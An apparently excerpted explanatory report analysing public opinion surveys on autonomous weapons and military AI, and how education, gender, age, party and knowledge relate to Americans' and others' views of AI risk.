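The average stayed steady, but opposition changed considerably within countries. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* reports that opposition rose in 13 of the 26 countries that Ipsos had polled in 2018, with the largest rise, 16 points, in Brazil. It doesn't list the falls. Opposition in France fell from 59 per cent in 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), to 47 per cent two years later, and in South Korea it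 fell from 74 to 65 per cent.

Ipsos estimates that a result from 1,000 people is accurate to within about 5 points after weighting, so a change between two such samples has a margin of error of about 7 points (√(5² + 5²)). The changes in France and Brazil are well outside that margin. Brazil's sample represents its better-connected citizens, and a change in who joined the panel might explain the rise there. That explanation is less plausible for France, where Ipsos considers its sample representative of the general public.

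The third wave also included people aged 65 to 74, whom Ipsos had left out in 2018. Older respondents were more opposed than younger ones, so opposition among people under 65 may have fallen slightly even though the overall figure stayed at 61 per cent.

Ipsos asked opponents which of several concerns they shared. In the third wave, 66 per cent agreed that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Fifty-three per cent said they would be unaccountable, 42 per cent feared technical failures and 24 per cent thought the weapons would be illegal. Opponents made up 61 per cent of respondents, so about 40 per cent of all respondents shared the moral concern. This is the polls' best evidence for moral conviction.

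However, the four shares add up to 185 per cent, so the average opponent ticked nearly two reasons. Someone who ticked both the moral line and technical failures could be like either Amina or Ben. In 2018, 85 per cent of French opponents chose the moral reason, the highest share in any country, and French opposition then fell by 12 points. Ipsos polled different people each time, but a drop that large would be surprising if most French opponents had held a fixed moral rule.

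### Six military uses in nine countries

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 1,000 adult internet users in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

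The uses differ in whether they directly involve lethal force and in how much the AI does without a person. The nine-country figures below are simple averages of the countries' scores.

| What the AI does | Lethal? | Nine countries | Britain | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | No | 5.27 | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | No | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
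| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 5.10 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.36 |
| Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | Yes | 5.05 | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | Yes | 4.92 | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 4.51 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 5.06 |

In every country, people accepted the three non-lethal uses more readily than the three lethal ones, and they accepted the autonomous system that destroys enemy units least. The table shows the largest drop in acceptance when no human takes part in a lethal decision. People accepted software that identifies targets for air strikes, much like the systems the US military used in Iran, nearly as readily as software that helps soldiers escape.

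Britain was the only country where the autonomous system scored below 4, the midpoint of the scale. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5 at one point, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) Even the British result is close to neutral. If the 767 people who rated this item resemble a random sample, the margin of error on their average is about 0.14, which gives a range of 3.75 to 4.03 that includes the midpoint.

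British opinion was widely divided, although the average answer was neutral. Many people found the system plainly inappropriate, and about as many found it plainly appropriate. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 1.94 in Britain, close to the 2 it would have been if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven points. Chinese answers were closer together, with a standard deviation of 1.43.

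The averages are probably a little too favourable. Respondents could answer "cannot assess", and about 12 per cent of the full sample rated none of the six uses. In France, 28.5 per cent chose "cannot assess" for all six, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People who rated nothing tended to object more strongly to machines making life-and-death decisions, so the country averages leave out some of those most likely to oppose these weapons.

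### Why the two surveys differ

Ipsos ran the fieldwork for both projects, but their results for Spain and Britain differ. In the Campaign's third poll, 66 per cent of Spaniards and 56 per cent of Britons opposed autonomous weapons. In the nine-country survey, Spain had the highest European score for the autonomous system (4.87) and Britain the lowest.

Part of the difference may come from how people use rating scales, since a Spaniard and a Briton with the same opinion might pick different numbers. Jungherr and colleagues' statistical checks suggest comparing the countries' averages with caution. The French results are at least consistent, as 30 per cent of French respondents were unsure in the Campaign's third poll, the most of any country, and the French were also the most likely to say they couldn't assess military AI.

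The descriptions differ too. The Campaign's poll was about weapons that pick their own targets in war. Jungherr and colleagues described an "AI-controlled defence system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", which sounds more like a missile shield than a killer robot, and the phrase "enemy units" implies that the machine has found the right target. They acknowledge this limit and expect that an offensive weapon would have drawn stronger objections from people who oppose machine killing on principle.

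Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the spread of drone warfare also came between the two surveys. Because the questions differed, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much from the war.

### What goes with acceptance

Jungherr and colleagues also measured people's broader beliefs and estimated how much each one adds to a person's rating, holding the other beliefs, age, gender, education and country constant. They expressed each belief in standard deviations to make the estimates comparable. For belief in AI's benefits, one standard deviation is about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale.

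| Belief, one standard deviation stronger | Change in average rating of all six uses | Change in rating of the autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Military force can be justified | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| AI poses risks to society | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Machines must not decide to kill | −0.02 | −0.17 |

People whose faith in AI's benefits is one standard deviation above average typically rate the six uses 0.63 points higher, and the autonomous lethal system 0.74 points higher, than people with average faith who are alike in every other measured way. The questions about benefits covered matters such as economic growth and government planning, not war. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people judge military AI largely by what they think of AI in general.

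A person's moral objection to machines that kill has almost no connection with their overall rating of the six uses. This isn't strong evidence against the conviction view, because someone who believes that machines must never kill has no reason to object to satellite analysis. The autonomous lethal system is a fairer test, and there the objection lowers the rating by 0.17 points. Jungherr and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, but the pattern is consistent. The link with the objection is slightly positive for the non-lethal uses (+0.04), negative for the lethal ones (−0.08) and most negative for the autonomous lethal system.

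Still, 0.17 points is a small effect for such a popular moral rule. On average, Germans rated their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control at 6.17 out of 7, and Britons rated theirs at 6.13. Yet the same Germans gave the machine that destroys enemy units on its own a score of 4.15. If everyone who endorsed the rule had applied it, that score would have been close to 1.

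Some respondents may have pictured the "enemy units" as drones or empty vehicles, with no lives at stake. Others may treat "never" as an ideal that allows exceptions in self-defence. Agreeing with a moral principle in a survey is easy, but a specific case gives people a reason to weigh the principle against other concerns.

American polls that ask only about the principle also find large majorities for human control. In Morning Consult's February 2026 survey, 79 per cent said that a human being should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In March, the firm polled 2,200 adults for an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), and 73 per cent said that military policy should require a human operator to approve a kill by an AI-powered system. But 75 per cent in the February poll also said that AI is not *yet* reliable enough for life-or-death decisions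 without human oversight. At least 54 per cent (79 + 75 − 100) must have agreed with both statements, giving Amina's answer and Ben's in the same interview.

### Why people who fear AI may accept it in war

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who worried more about job losses, manipulated voters, loss of control and threats to humanity's existence from AI were slightly more accepting of its military use, even of the autonomous lethal system. The researchers had predicted the opposite before the fieldwork.

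Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is the logic of an arms race. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous, and who expect hostile states to use it, may conclude that their own country needs it too, so their worry becomes a reason for support. The second is that people who rate the risks highly regard AI as important. They may see both great promise and great danger in it, perhaps because they know more about it. Their high risk scores would then reflect how much AI matters to them more than a wish to keep it out of use.

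Another possibility is that some people tick high numbers whatever the statement. That habit would raise their scores for AI's risks, its benefits and its military uses together. It would also help explain why people with more confidence in international rules were keener on military AI, when Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. If the habit is common, it has probably made principled opposition look weaker than it is, because all three statements that measure opposition invite agreement.

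The survey questioned each person once, so it can't show which explanation is right. An experiment could test the arms-race explanation by telling a random half of the respondents that a rival state is building autonomous weapons, then checking whether worried people in that half are more accepting of the weapons than worried people in the other half.

International tensions were modestly related to opinion in some countries. People in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain who distrusted Russia more were slightly more accepting of military AI, by about 0.05 points for each step on the seven-point trust scale. In Britain and the United States, those who trusted the US more were more accepting. But differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the rest was among people in the same country. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia, Israel or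 India, where people may see these weapons differently.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Rosendorf and colleagues tested the role of circumstances directly. In June 2022 they recruited 999 Americans through Prolific, with quotas for gender and party, and told them about a UN-backed force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Intelligence had located a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could send a drone whose human pilot decides what to hit, or one whose computer program decides. Respondents had to say which they preferred.

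All participants read that the strike might hit civilians mistaken for targets, and a randomly chosen fifth of them got no further information. The other four groups also read figures, said to come from earlier operations, for how often each type of drone mistook civilians for insurgents. One group read that the risks were equal, another that the piloted drone's risk was somewhat higher, and a third that it was much higher. The last group read that the risks were equal and that military officers would be held responsible for any unlawful deaths.

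A general warning, with no figures | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher with the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher with the piloted drone | about 66% |

The last three shares follow from the odds ratios that Rosendorf and colleagues report. Odds are the share who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who didn't, or 7/93 = 0.075 for people who read the warning without figures. Equal risk roughly doubled the odds to 0.15, or a share of 13 per cent. A modest advantage for the autonomous drone multiplied the odds by another 10.24, to 1.55, or 61 per cent. The further rise to 66 per cent is small enough that it could be due to chance.

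There is strong evidence that much of the opposition to autonomous weapons depends on circumstances. Most people had assumed that the computer would make more mistakes than a human pilot. In a separate survey of 300 Americans by Rosendorf and colleagues, people put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. When the researchers told people that the computer was somewhat safer, a majority chose it.

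The experiment also provides evidence for the conviction view. When the risks were equal, about 87 per cent still wanted a human to decide. Many of them must have had only a mild preference, because a modest difference in risk changed so many answers. But when the piloted drone was much more likely to hit civilians, about a third still preferred it. Some of these people may share Amina's conviction so firmly that they would accept more civilian deaths to keep a human in charge. Others may have doubted the figures, since a paragraph in a survey can't outweigh years of news about faulty software.

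Respondents had to choose between two drones and could not call off the strike. This helps to separate views on autonomy from opposition to drone strikes in general. It also means that the 61 per cent who chose the autonomous drone don't necessarily support autonomous weapons. Some may have thought the strike was wrong and picked the drone that would do less harm.

### Accountability and dignity

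Rosendorf and colleagues also tested two of the campaigners' moral and legal arguments. The first is that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a killing that no human chose, because officers would have an excuse and a machine can't stand trial. In another of their surveys, of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than by a piloted one. But these people were no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone. In the main experiment, assuring people that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths made no significant difference either.

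This is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos polls, in which more than half of opponents said the weapons would be unaccountable. The difference probably comes from the method. Ipsos offered accountability on a list, so people who already opposed the weapons could tick it even if it hadn't decided their opinion. When Rosendorf and colleagues asked people to explain their choice in their own words, hardly anyone mentioned accountability.

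The other argument concerns human dignity. Its supporters say that a machine can't understand what a life is worth, so letting an algorithm kill a person treats that person as a data point. Critics reply that victims may not care whether a person or a program fired the missile, and that soldiers often fall short of the ideal too. A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of the participants further questions, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously.

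People with stronger concerns of this kind were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many set the concern aside when that drone was less likely to hit civilians. Few respondents thought in terms of dignity. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. One person in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", which is a moral objection to who kills more than to how the victim dies.

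### Purpose, rivals and a treaty

Circumstances other than accuracy could also matter. In experiments from 2015, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz described different situations to members of the US public. Biały and colleagues report that support for autonomous weapons was 41 or 61 per cent, depending on the weapons' purpose and effectiveness. People with a fixed rule against such weapons would oppose them in every situation, so they cannot account for the 20-point difference. Even in the more favourable case, 39 per cent withheld their support, similar to the third who insisted on a human pilot in the Nigerian scenario.

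The two experiments measured different things, so the similar figures may be a coincidence. If they aren't, about a third of Americans may hold a view that facts about performance don't easily change, while the rest of the opposition is open to argument. Horowitz later came to a mixed view, finding with Sarah Maxey that some opponents hold moral convictions and others care mainly about results, as Jungherr and colleagues report. Most of this experimental evidence is American, though Biały and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Japan by Koki Arai and Masakazu Matsumoto. Rosendorf and colleagues warn that people in other countries may weigh the arguments differently.

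Opinion also depends on what other countries do. Axios reports that 48 per cent of Americans in a 2025 Gallup survey opposed the development of AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but that opinion changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. Gallup describes support for such weapons as conditional on other nations developing them first. The questions were not limited to autonomous weapons.

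In Morning Consult's February 2026 survey, 49 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, 21 per cent wanted it to develop and deploy them, and 13 per cent opposed even research. When the pollster mentioned enemies who might use such weapons against the United States, 71 per cent agreed that the country should research and develop them, even if it chose not to deploy them. The mention of enemies, which was the point of the question, may have raised that figure.

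In October 2019, YouGov polled people in ten EU countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and 73 per cent said that their government should work towards an international ban on autonomous weapons, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 30 countries had called for a ban by then. Someone could support a treaty and still want their own army to have these weapons if the talks failed and its rivals had them. Their support for the treaty could also depend on whether those rivals signed it, and the phrase "international ban" doesn't specify whether they would.

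Ben would support a treaty only while the software made more mistakes than a pilot. For this reason, Rosendorf and colleagues doubt that public support for a ban would last if autonomous weapons became better than humans at telling soldiers from civilians. They don't see this as an argument against regulation, since the technology may never become that good and part of the opposition is moral. They advise campaigners to make the moral argument as well as the one about accidents, because a campaign based only on accidents would lose people like Ben as the machines improved.

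## Education, compared with gender, age and politics

People's views on autonomous weapons depend on the circumstances a pollster describes, but people who hear the same description also disagree. In the United States, political party predicts a person's answer far better than a university degree does. A degree matters more for how much people say they know about AI.

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 American adults by telephone and published their answers by education, gender, generation and party. The same people answered every question, so the gaps between groups can be compared directly. In the table, "degree" means a four-year college degree, Gen Z means adults born from 1997 to 2008, and Baby Boomers means those born from 1946 to 1964.

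| Answer (%) | Degree / no degree | Women / men | Gen Z / Baby Boomers | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know hardly anything about AI | 9 / 25 | 20 / 19 | 10 / 24 | 16 / 22 |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 43 / 31 | 31 / 40 | 35 / 34 | 31 / 38 |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 86 / 77 | 87 / 73 | 78 / 82 | 89 / 78 |
| Very concerned about AI | 39 / 38 | 44 / 32 | 35 / 39 | 49 / 28 |
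| Oppose the military using AI to select targets | 54 / 50 | 55 / 48 | 69 / 40 | 72 / 27 |

Chance could explain the smaller gaps. After allowing for weighting, the margin of error for the difference between graduates and everyone else is about 7 points. The education gap on military targets is only 4 points, while the party gap is 45 points.

### Knowing about AI and its risks

A quarter of Americans without a degree said they knew hardly anything about AI, compared with 9 per cent of graduates. This is the largest education gap in the table. Men and women were about equally likely to say this, but older and poorer people were more likely to. Half of the Silent Generation, born from 1928 to 1945, said they knew hardly anything, as did 24 per cent of people in households earning under $50,000, compared with 8 per cent in households earning over $200,000.

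Age alone can create an education gap. In the invented poll below, 1,000 people say whether they have heard that some scientists think AI could cause human extinction.

| Age | Graduates who had heard | Non-graduates who had heard |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| 50 and over | 40 of 100 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All ages | 280 of 400 (70%) | 320 of 600 (53%) |

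Graduates are 17 points ahead of non-graduates overall, but there is no gap within any age group. The overall gap arises only because graduates tend to be younger, with three quarters of them under 50 compared with a third of non-graduates.

Age probably doesn't explain the education gap Quinnipiac found, because American graduates aren't younger than other adults. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours government oversight of AI, polled 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows that 26 per cent of voters under 35 had a four-year degree, compared with 40 per cent of those aged 50 or over. Many of the youngest were presumably still studying. Graduates are therefore slightly more likely than other adults to be in the age groups that say they know least, so comparing people of the same age would probably show a wider education gap. Income is harder to rule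 out, because graduates earn more and Quinnipiac's tables don't break down answers by education and income together.

Age can explain part of other education gaps. In the AIPI poll, 68 per cent of graduates and 63 per cent of non-graduates supported a formal safety review for the most advanced AI models. Support rose from 44 per cent among voters under 35 to 74 per cent among those aged 65 or over. If support depended on age alone, we would expect about 66 per cent support among graduates and 64 per cent among non-graduates, given the age mix of each group. Age would then account for roughly half of the 5-point gap, and the rest is small enough to be chance.

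Quinnipiac's question measures self-rated knowledge of AI in general, not of its long-term risks. A graduate who uses a chatbot every day may never have read about loss of control. In their British survey, Elsey and Moss found no clear link between education and naming AI as a cause of extinction without a prompt. Graduates tend to feel more familiar with AI, but there is little sign that a degree makes people more likely to think of AI as a threat to humanity.

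### Approving of AI

Education used to predict approval of AI strongly. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 57 per cent of Americans with a four-year degree supported developing AI, compared with 29 per cent of those with a high-school education or less (Centre for the Governance of AI, *General attitudes toward AI*). A degree still predicted support after they controlled for age, gender, income, party, religion and programming experience. Higher income, being male and being a Democrat also predicted support.

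Graduates were still more enthusiastic about AI in March 2026. In the Quinnipiac poll, 43 per cent of them were excited about it, 12 points more than people without a degree, and 40 per cent expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives, 9 points more. These gaps can't be compared directly with the 28-point gap in 2018, because Quinnipiac's group without a degree includes people who attended some college. Graduates also seem to view the industry more favourably. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 75 per cent of white graduates thought that AI companies encourage the use of AI to make everyday tasks easier, compared with 64 per cent of white adults without a degree. CBS gave education figures only for white respondents, a common practice in American polling that leaves out a large part of the public.

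Zhang and Dafoe suggested that less educated people were less enthusiastic because automation threatened their jobs more. That was plausible in 2018, but graduates now worry about their jobs as much as everyone else does:

- In a June 2026 poll, 53 per cent of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and the worry was spread fairly evenly by age, gender and education, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).
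- Quinnipiac asked people in work whether AI might make their jobs obsolete. Thirty per cent of graduates were concerned, and so were 30 per cent of the others.
- Gallup asked workers about technology in general. The share of graduates who feared it would make their jobs obsolete rose from 8 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2023, as WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* reports, and then to 29 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* (2026). Among all workers it is 27 per cent.

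Graduates are still more enthusiastic about AI than non-graduates, even though they have begun to fear for their jobs, so job security can't be the whole explanation. They may get more out of the technology. Half of employed graduates in the Quinnipiac poll use AI at work, compared with 22 per cent of workers without a degree.

Women are consistently less positive about AI than men. Zhang and Dafoe found that 35 per cent of women supported developing AI, compared with 41 per cent of the whole sample. In 2026, 61 per cent of women and 49 per cent of men told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. This 12-point gap is wider than the 7-point gap between people without a degree (58 per cent) and people with one (51 per cent). Gender and education may reinforce each other. In an April 2026 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 60 per cent of women without a degree had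 an unfavourable view of AI, compared with 54 per cent of all voters, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

The effect of age depends on the question. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65 per cent of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59 per cent of those in their thirties and 53 per cent of people aged 40 or over, The Pulse of NH reports. In a Gallup survey for Bentley University, nearly half of 18- to 29-year-olds said that AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. But when Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives, 55 per cent of Gen Z and 58 per cent of Baby Boomers expected more harm than good. Young people may be thinking of the job market when they judge AI's effect on society, since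 81 per cent of Gen Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66 per cent of Baby Boomers.

### Worrying about extinction

Few breakdowns by education are available for fear of extinction. News reports on the autumn 2026 polls usually divided the answers by politics, and Politico did not reply by deadline when Blaze News asked about its respondents' demographics. The closest evidence is on concern about AI in general. In the Quinnipiac poll, graduates are 9 points more likely to be concerned, but 8 of those points come from people who are only somewhat concerned. The share who are very concerned is almost the same, at 39 per cent of graduates and 38 per cent of others. If a degree led people to fear catastrophe, graduates should be noticeably more likely to be very concerned.

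*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. This contradicts the "knowledge deficit" model, which holds that people fear a technology because they don't understand it. Brauner and colleagues say educated people may approach AI more critically.

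Graduates in the Quinnipiac poll are both more excited and more worried about AI than non-graduates. Similarly, Dreksler and colleagues report that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about certain risks. None of this work measures worry about extinction separately, so graduates' extra worry may be about privacy or false information.

Political differences are better documented. In the October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos, 40 per cent of Democrats, 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Public First's September poll by 2024 vote. Two YouGov reports also cover politics. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares people by political outlook, and *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's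 effect* covers the fear that any technology, not only AI, will end the human race.

| Poll | What respondents said | Left (%) | Right (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61 (liberals) | 44 (conservatives) | 17 |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of extinction by AI | 40 (Democrats) | 24 (Republicans) | 16 |
| Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72 (by 2024 vote) | 61 (by 2024 vote) | 11 |
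| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46 (Democrats) | 37 (Republicans) | 9 |

In Public First's poll, 17 per cent of both the left and the right thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Most of the gap between them came from the next most serious answer, "significant risk", which 26 per cent of the left and 17 per cent of the right chose.

The political divide is new. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, so liberals have moved by 19 points and conservatives by one. One possible cause is that a Republican president now calls the warnings a hoax, which may reassure his supporters and alarm his opponents. Another is that liberals have come to dislike AI companies for other reasons and are therefore more willing to believe the worst of AI. The ABC poll gives some support to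 the second explanation, because the party gap was even wider on an economic question. Sixty-six per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality.

CBS News, however, concluded from its September poll with YouGov that views on AI don't closely follow age or partisanship. Instead, people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways too. The two findings are compatible if "closely" means a strong relationship. In the ABC poll, most Democrats, most Republicans and most independents did not see a high risk of extinction, so "not high" would be the best guess for any individual's answer, whatever their party. Party is related to people's answers, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement among them.

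Party affiliation also can't create much of a gap in concern between graduates and non-graduates. In the AIPI poll, graduates were 38 per cent Democrat and 32 per cent Republican, and non-graduates were 34 per cent Democrat and 36 per cent Republican. If fear of extinction depended only on party, and each party answered as it did in the ABC poll, about 33 per cent of graduates and 32 per cent of non-graduates would see a high risk. If a future poll finds that graduates are ten points more worried, party won't explain the difference.

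### Elite students in Beijing

If education alone made people fear extinction from AI, that fear should be common among students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. For *Survey*, an article in China Brief, Corvino and Li (2024) polled 1,028 of these students in April 2024. They recruited them through online forums open only to current students and paid them small sums.

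Eighty per cent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. Seventeen per cent worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64 per cent did not. The students ranked AI last as a likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when Corvino and Li asked which risks of AI concerned them most, existential risk received the second most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The students evidently consider extinction one of the more serious risks of AI but think it unlikely.

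The elite students are about as optimistic about AI as the Chinese public. Corvino and Li cite a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 78 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 35 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The students' figure differs from the Chinese public's by two points, whereas the gap between the two countries is 43 points. Ipsos' online sample in China was probably more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, so the real gap between the students and the average citizen may be larger. Even so, a person's country appears to matter far more than attending a top university.

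The students showed a gender gap similar to the American one, with 83 per cent of men and 76 per cent of women expecting more good than harm.

The survey has no comparison group of less educated Chinese people, so it can't measure the effect of education directly. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and in an authoritarian state some may have chosen answers that sounded safe. That matters most for the questions about regulation and cooperation with the United States, which touch on government policy. The fieldwork also took place more than two years before the alarming news of September 2026. The survey is still a useful counterexample, because the students had about as much education as any group in the world and little fear of extinction.

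### Opposing military AI

Quinnipiac asked about the military using AI to select targets, which could mean an autonomous weapon or a system whose suggestions an officer approves. Americans' answers still differed more by party and age than any others in the table. Seventy-two per cent of Democrats were opposed, compared with 27 per cent of Republicans. Opposition fell with each older generation, from 69 per cent in Gen Z to 32 per cent in the Silent Generation, though the poll must have interviewed few people over 80.

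The party gap may reflect views of who commands the military as much as views of the technology. The poll took place in March 2026, under President Trump and shortly after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Democrats who oppose AI targeting may be thinking of this administration's use of it, and a poll under a Democratic president could find a narrower gap. The parties also differed on surveillance, a non-lethal use of military AI, which 61 per cent of Republicans supported, compared with 30 per cent of Democrats.

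Education made almost no difference to views on AI targeting or surveillance. Among graduates, 54 per cent opposed AI targeting and 36 per cent supported it, compared with 50 and 35 per cent of non-graduates. On surveillance, the two groups differed by one percentage point. The main difference was that graduates were less likely to say they had no opinion (9 against 15 per cent). Among people who took a side, 60 per cent of graduates (54/90) and 59 per cent of non-graduates (50/85) opposed AI targeting.

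### Why graduates say "don't know" less often

Graduates are more likely than other people to have come across a subject before a pollster asks about it. When Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represent respondents' interests, 40 per cent of graduates chose "don't know enough", compared with 49 per cent of others. Among people who said they knew hardly anything about AI, 69 per cent chose it.

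Lack of knowledge may not be the only reason people decline to answer. In the AIPI poll, 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men were not sure whether they supported a formal safety review for AI models. In the Quinnipiac poll, fewer women than men said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI (41 against 49 per cent), but almost the same share of each said they knew hardly anything (20 and 19 per cent). Some people may be more willing to give an opinion when they know little. Years of exams and seminars may teach graduates to do this, and may make them more embarrassed to admit that they have no view.

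The difference affects any figure that counts everyone who doesn't give a particular answer as unaware or unconcerned. Another AIPI question asked whether the government should review advanced AI models before release or rely mostly on companies to test their own.

| Answer | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a safety review | 72% | 65% |
| Prefers to rely mostly on companies | 22% | 20% |
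| Not sure | 6% | 15% |
| Wants a safety review, among those with a view | 77% | 76% |

Support for safety is 7 points higher among graduates in the first row, but the gap almost disappears once the unsure are left out. Graduates are also slightly more likely to support the opposite policy, because more of them chose an option. If a pollster counted support for a review as a sign of awareness, many of the non-graduates classed as unaware would be people who hadn't made up their minds.

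"Don't know" answers also affect comparisons between countries. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that 82 per cent of Americans agreed that AI and robots require careful management, which was lower than in most EU countries and below the EU average of 88 per cent. The Centre for the Governance of AI attributes this partly to the high share of Americans who said "don't know". Six per cent of Americans and 7 per cent of EU residents disagreed, so among people who took a side, 93 per cent agreed in both places.

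Leaving out the unsure assumes that they would divide in the same way as everyone else, but they may be less interested in AI, and so less likely to worry about it if they had to choose. Leaving them out also does not remove every gap between graduates and non-graduates. When AIPI asked whether the government or AI companies should lead on safety standards, 68 per cent of graduates and 58 per cent of non-graduates chose the government. Among those with a view, the figures were 76 and 69 per cent, so the gap narrowed from 10 points to about 7.

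## Technical enthusiasm and knowledge of AI

Two graduates with the same degree can differ widely in their enthusiasm for technology. One may try every new AI model on the day of its release, while the other is slow to adopt new technology. The knowledge deficit model predicts that the enthusiast, who presumably understands technology better, will worry less about AI.

Surveys only partly support that prediction. One difficulty is that "technical enthusiasm" covers interest in technology, use of it, self-rated knowledge, tested knowledge, technical training and optimism, and a person can score high on some of these and low on others. The table gives the answers of two invented people as an example.

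| What the pollster measures | Typical question | Nadia, a student who uses a chatbot all day | Peter, a retired programmer who avoids chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | How interested are you in new technology? | Not very | Very |
| Use | How often do you use AI? | Every day | Never |
| Self-rated knowledge | How much do you know about AI? | A great deal | Not very much |
| Tested knowledge | Do email spam filters use AI? | "No" (wrong) | "Yes" (right) |
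| Technical training | Have you studied or worked in computing? | No | Yes |
| Optimism | Will AI do more good than harm? | Yes | No |

A pollster who asked only about use would class Nadia as the enthusiast, and one who asked only about training would pick Peter. Researchers seldom study interest by itself. It can distort the other measures, though, because people who find AI interesting are more likely to use it, study it and answer surveys about it.

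### Do people who know more worry less?

In May 2023 YouGov asked British adults how well they understood the issues surrounding AI and whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about its effects. ChatGPT was then about six months old, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. The first two columns of figures come from Dreksler and colleagues, and the other two are derived from those.

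| Claimed understanding of AI issues | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neither, or no view | Pessimists among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 43% | 17% | 52% |
| A fair amount | 27% | 37% | 36% | 58% |
| Not very much | 15% | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| None at all | 5% | 28% | 67% | 85% |

The table can be used to argue for or against the view that knowledge calms people. Among Britons who took a side, 85 per cent of those who claimed no understanding were pessimists, compared with 52 per cent of those who claimed a great deal (last column). But among all respondents, the share of pessimists rises from 28 to 43 per cent as claimed understanding increases (pessimism column).

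People who say they understand AI are more likely to be optimistic about it and also more likely to be pessimistic, though the increase in optimism is larger. The biggest change is in the share with no view either way, which falls from 67 to 17 per cent.

Dreksler and colleagues suggest that as people learn more about AI, they become somewhat more likely to move from neutrality to optimism than to pessimism. That is possible, but YouGov surveyed each person only once, so the data don't show whether anyone's views changed as they learned. People who already feel strongly about AI may instead read more about it and then say that they understand it.

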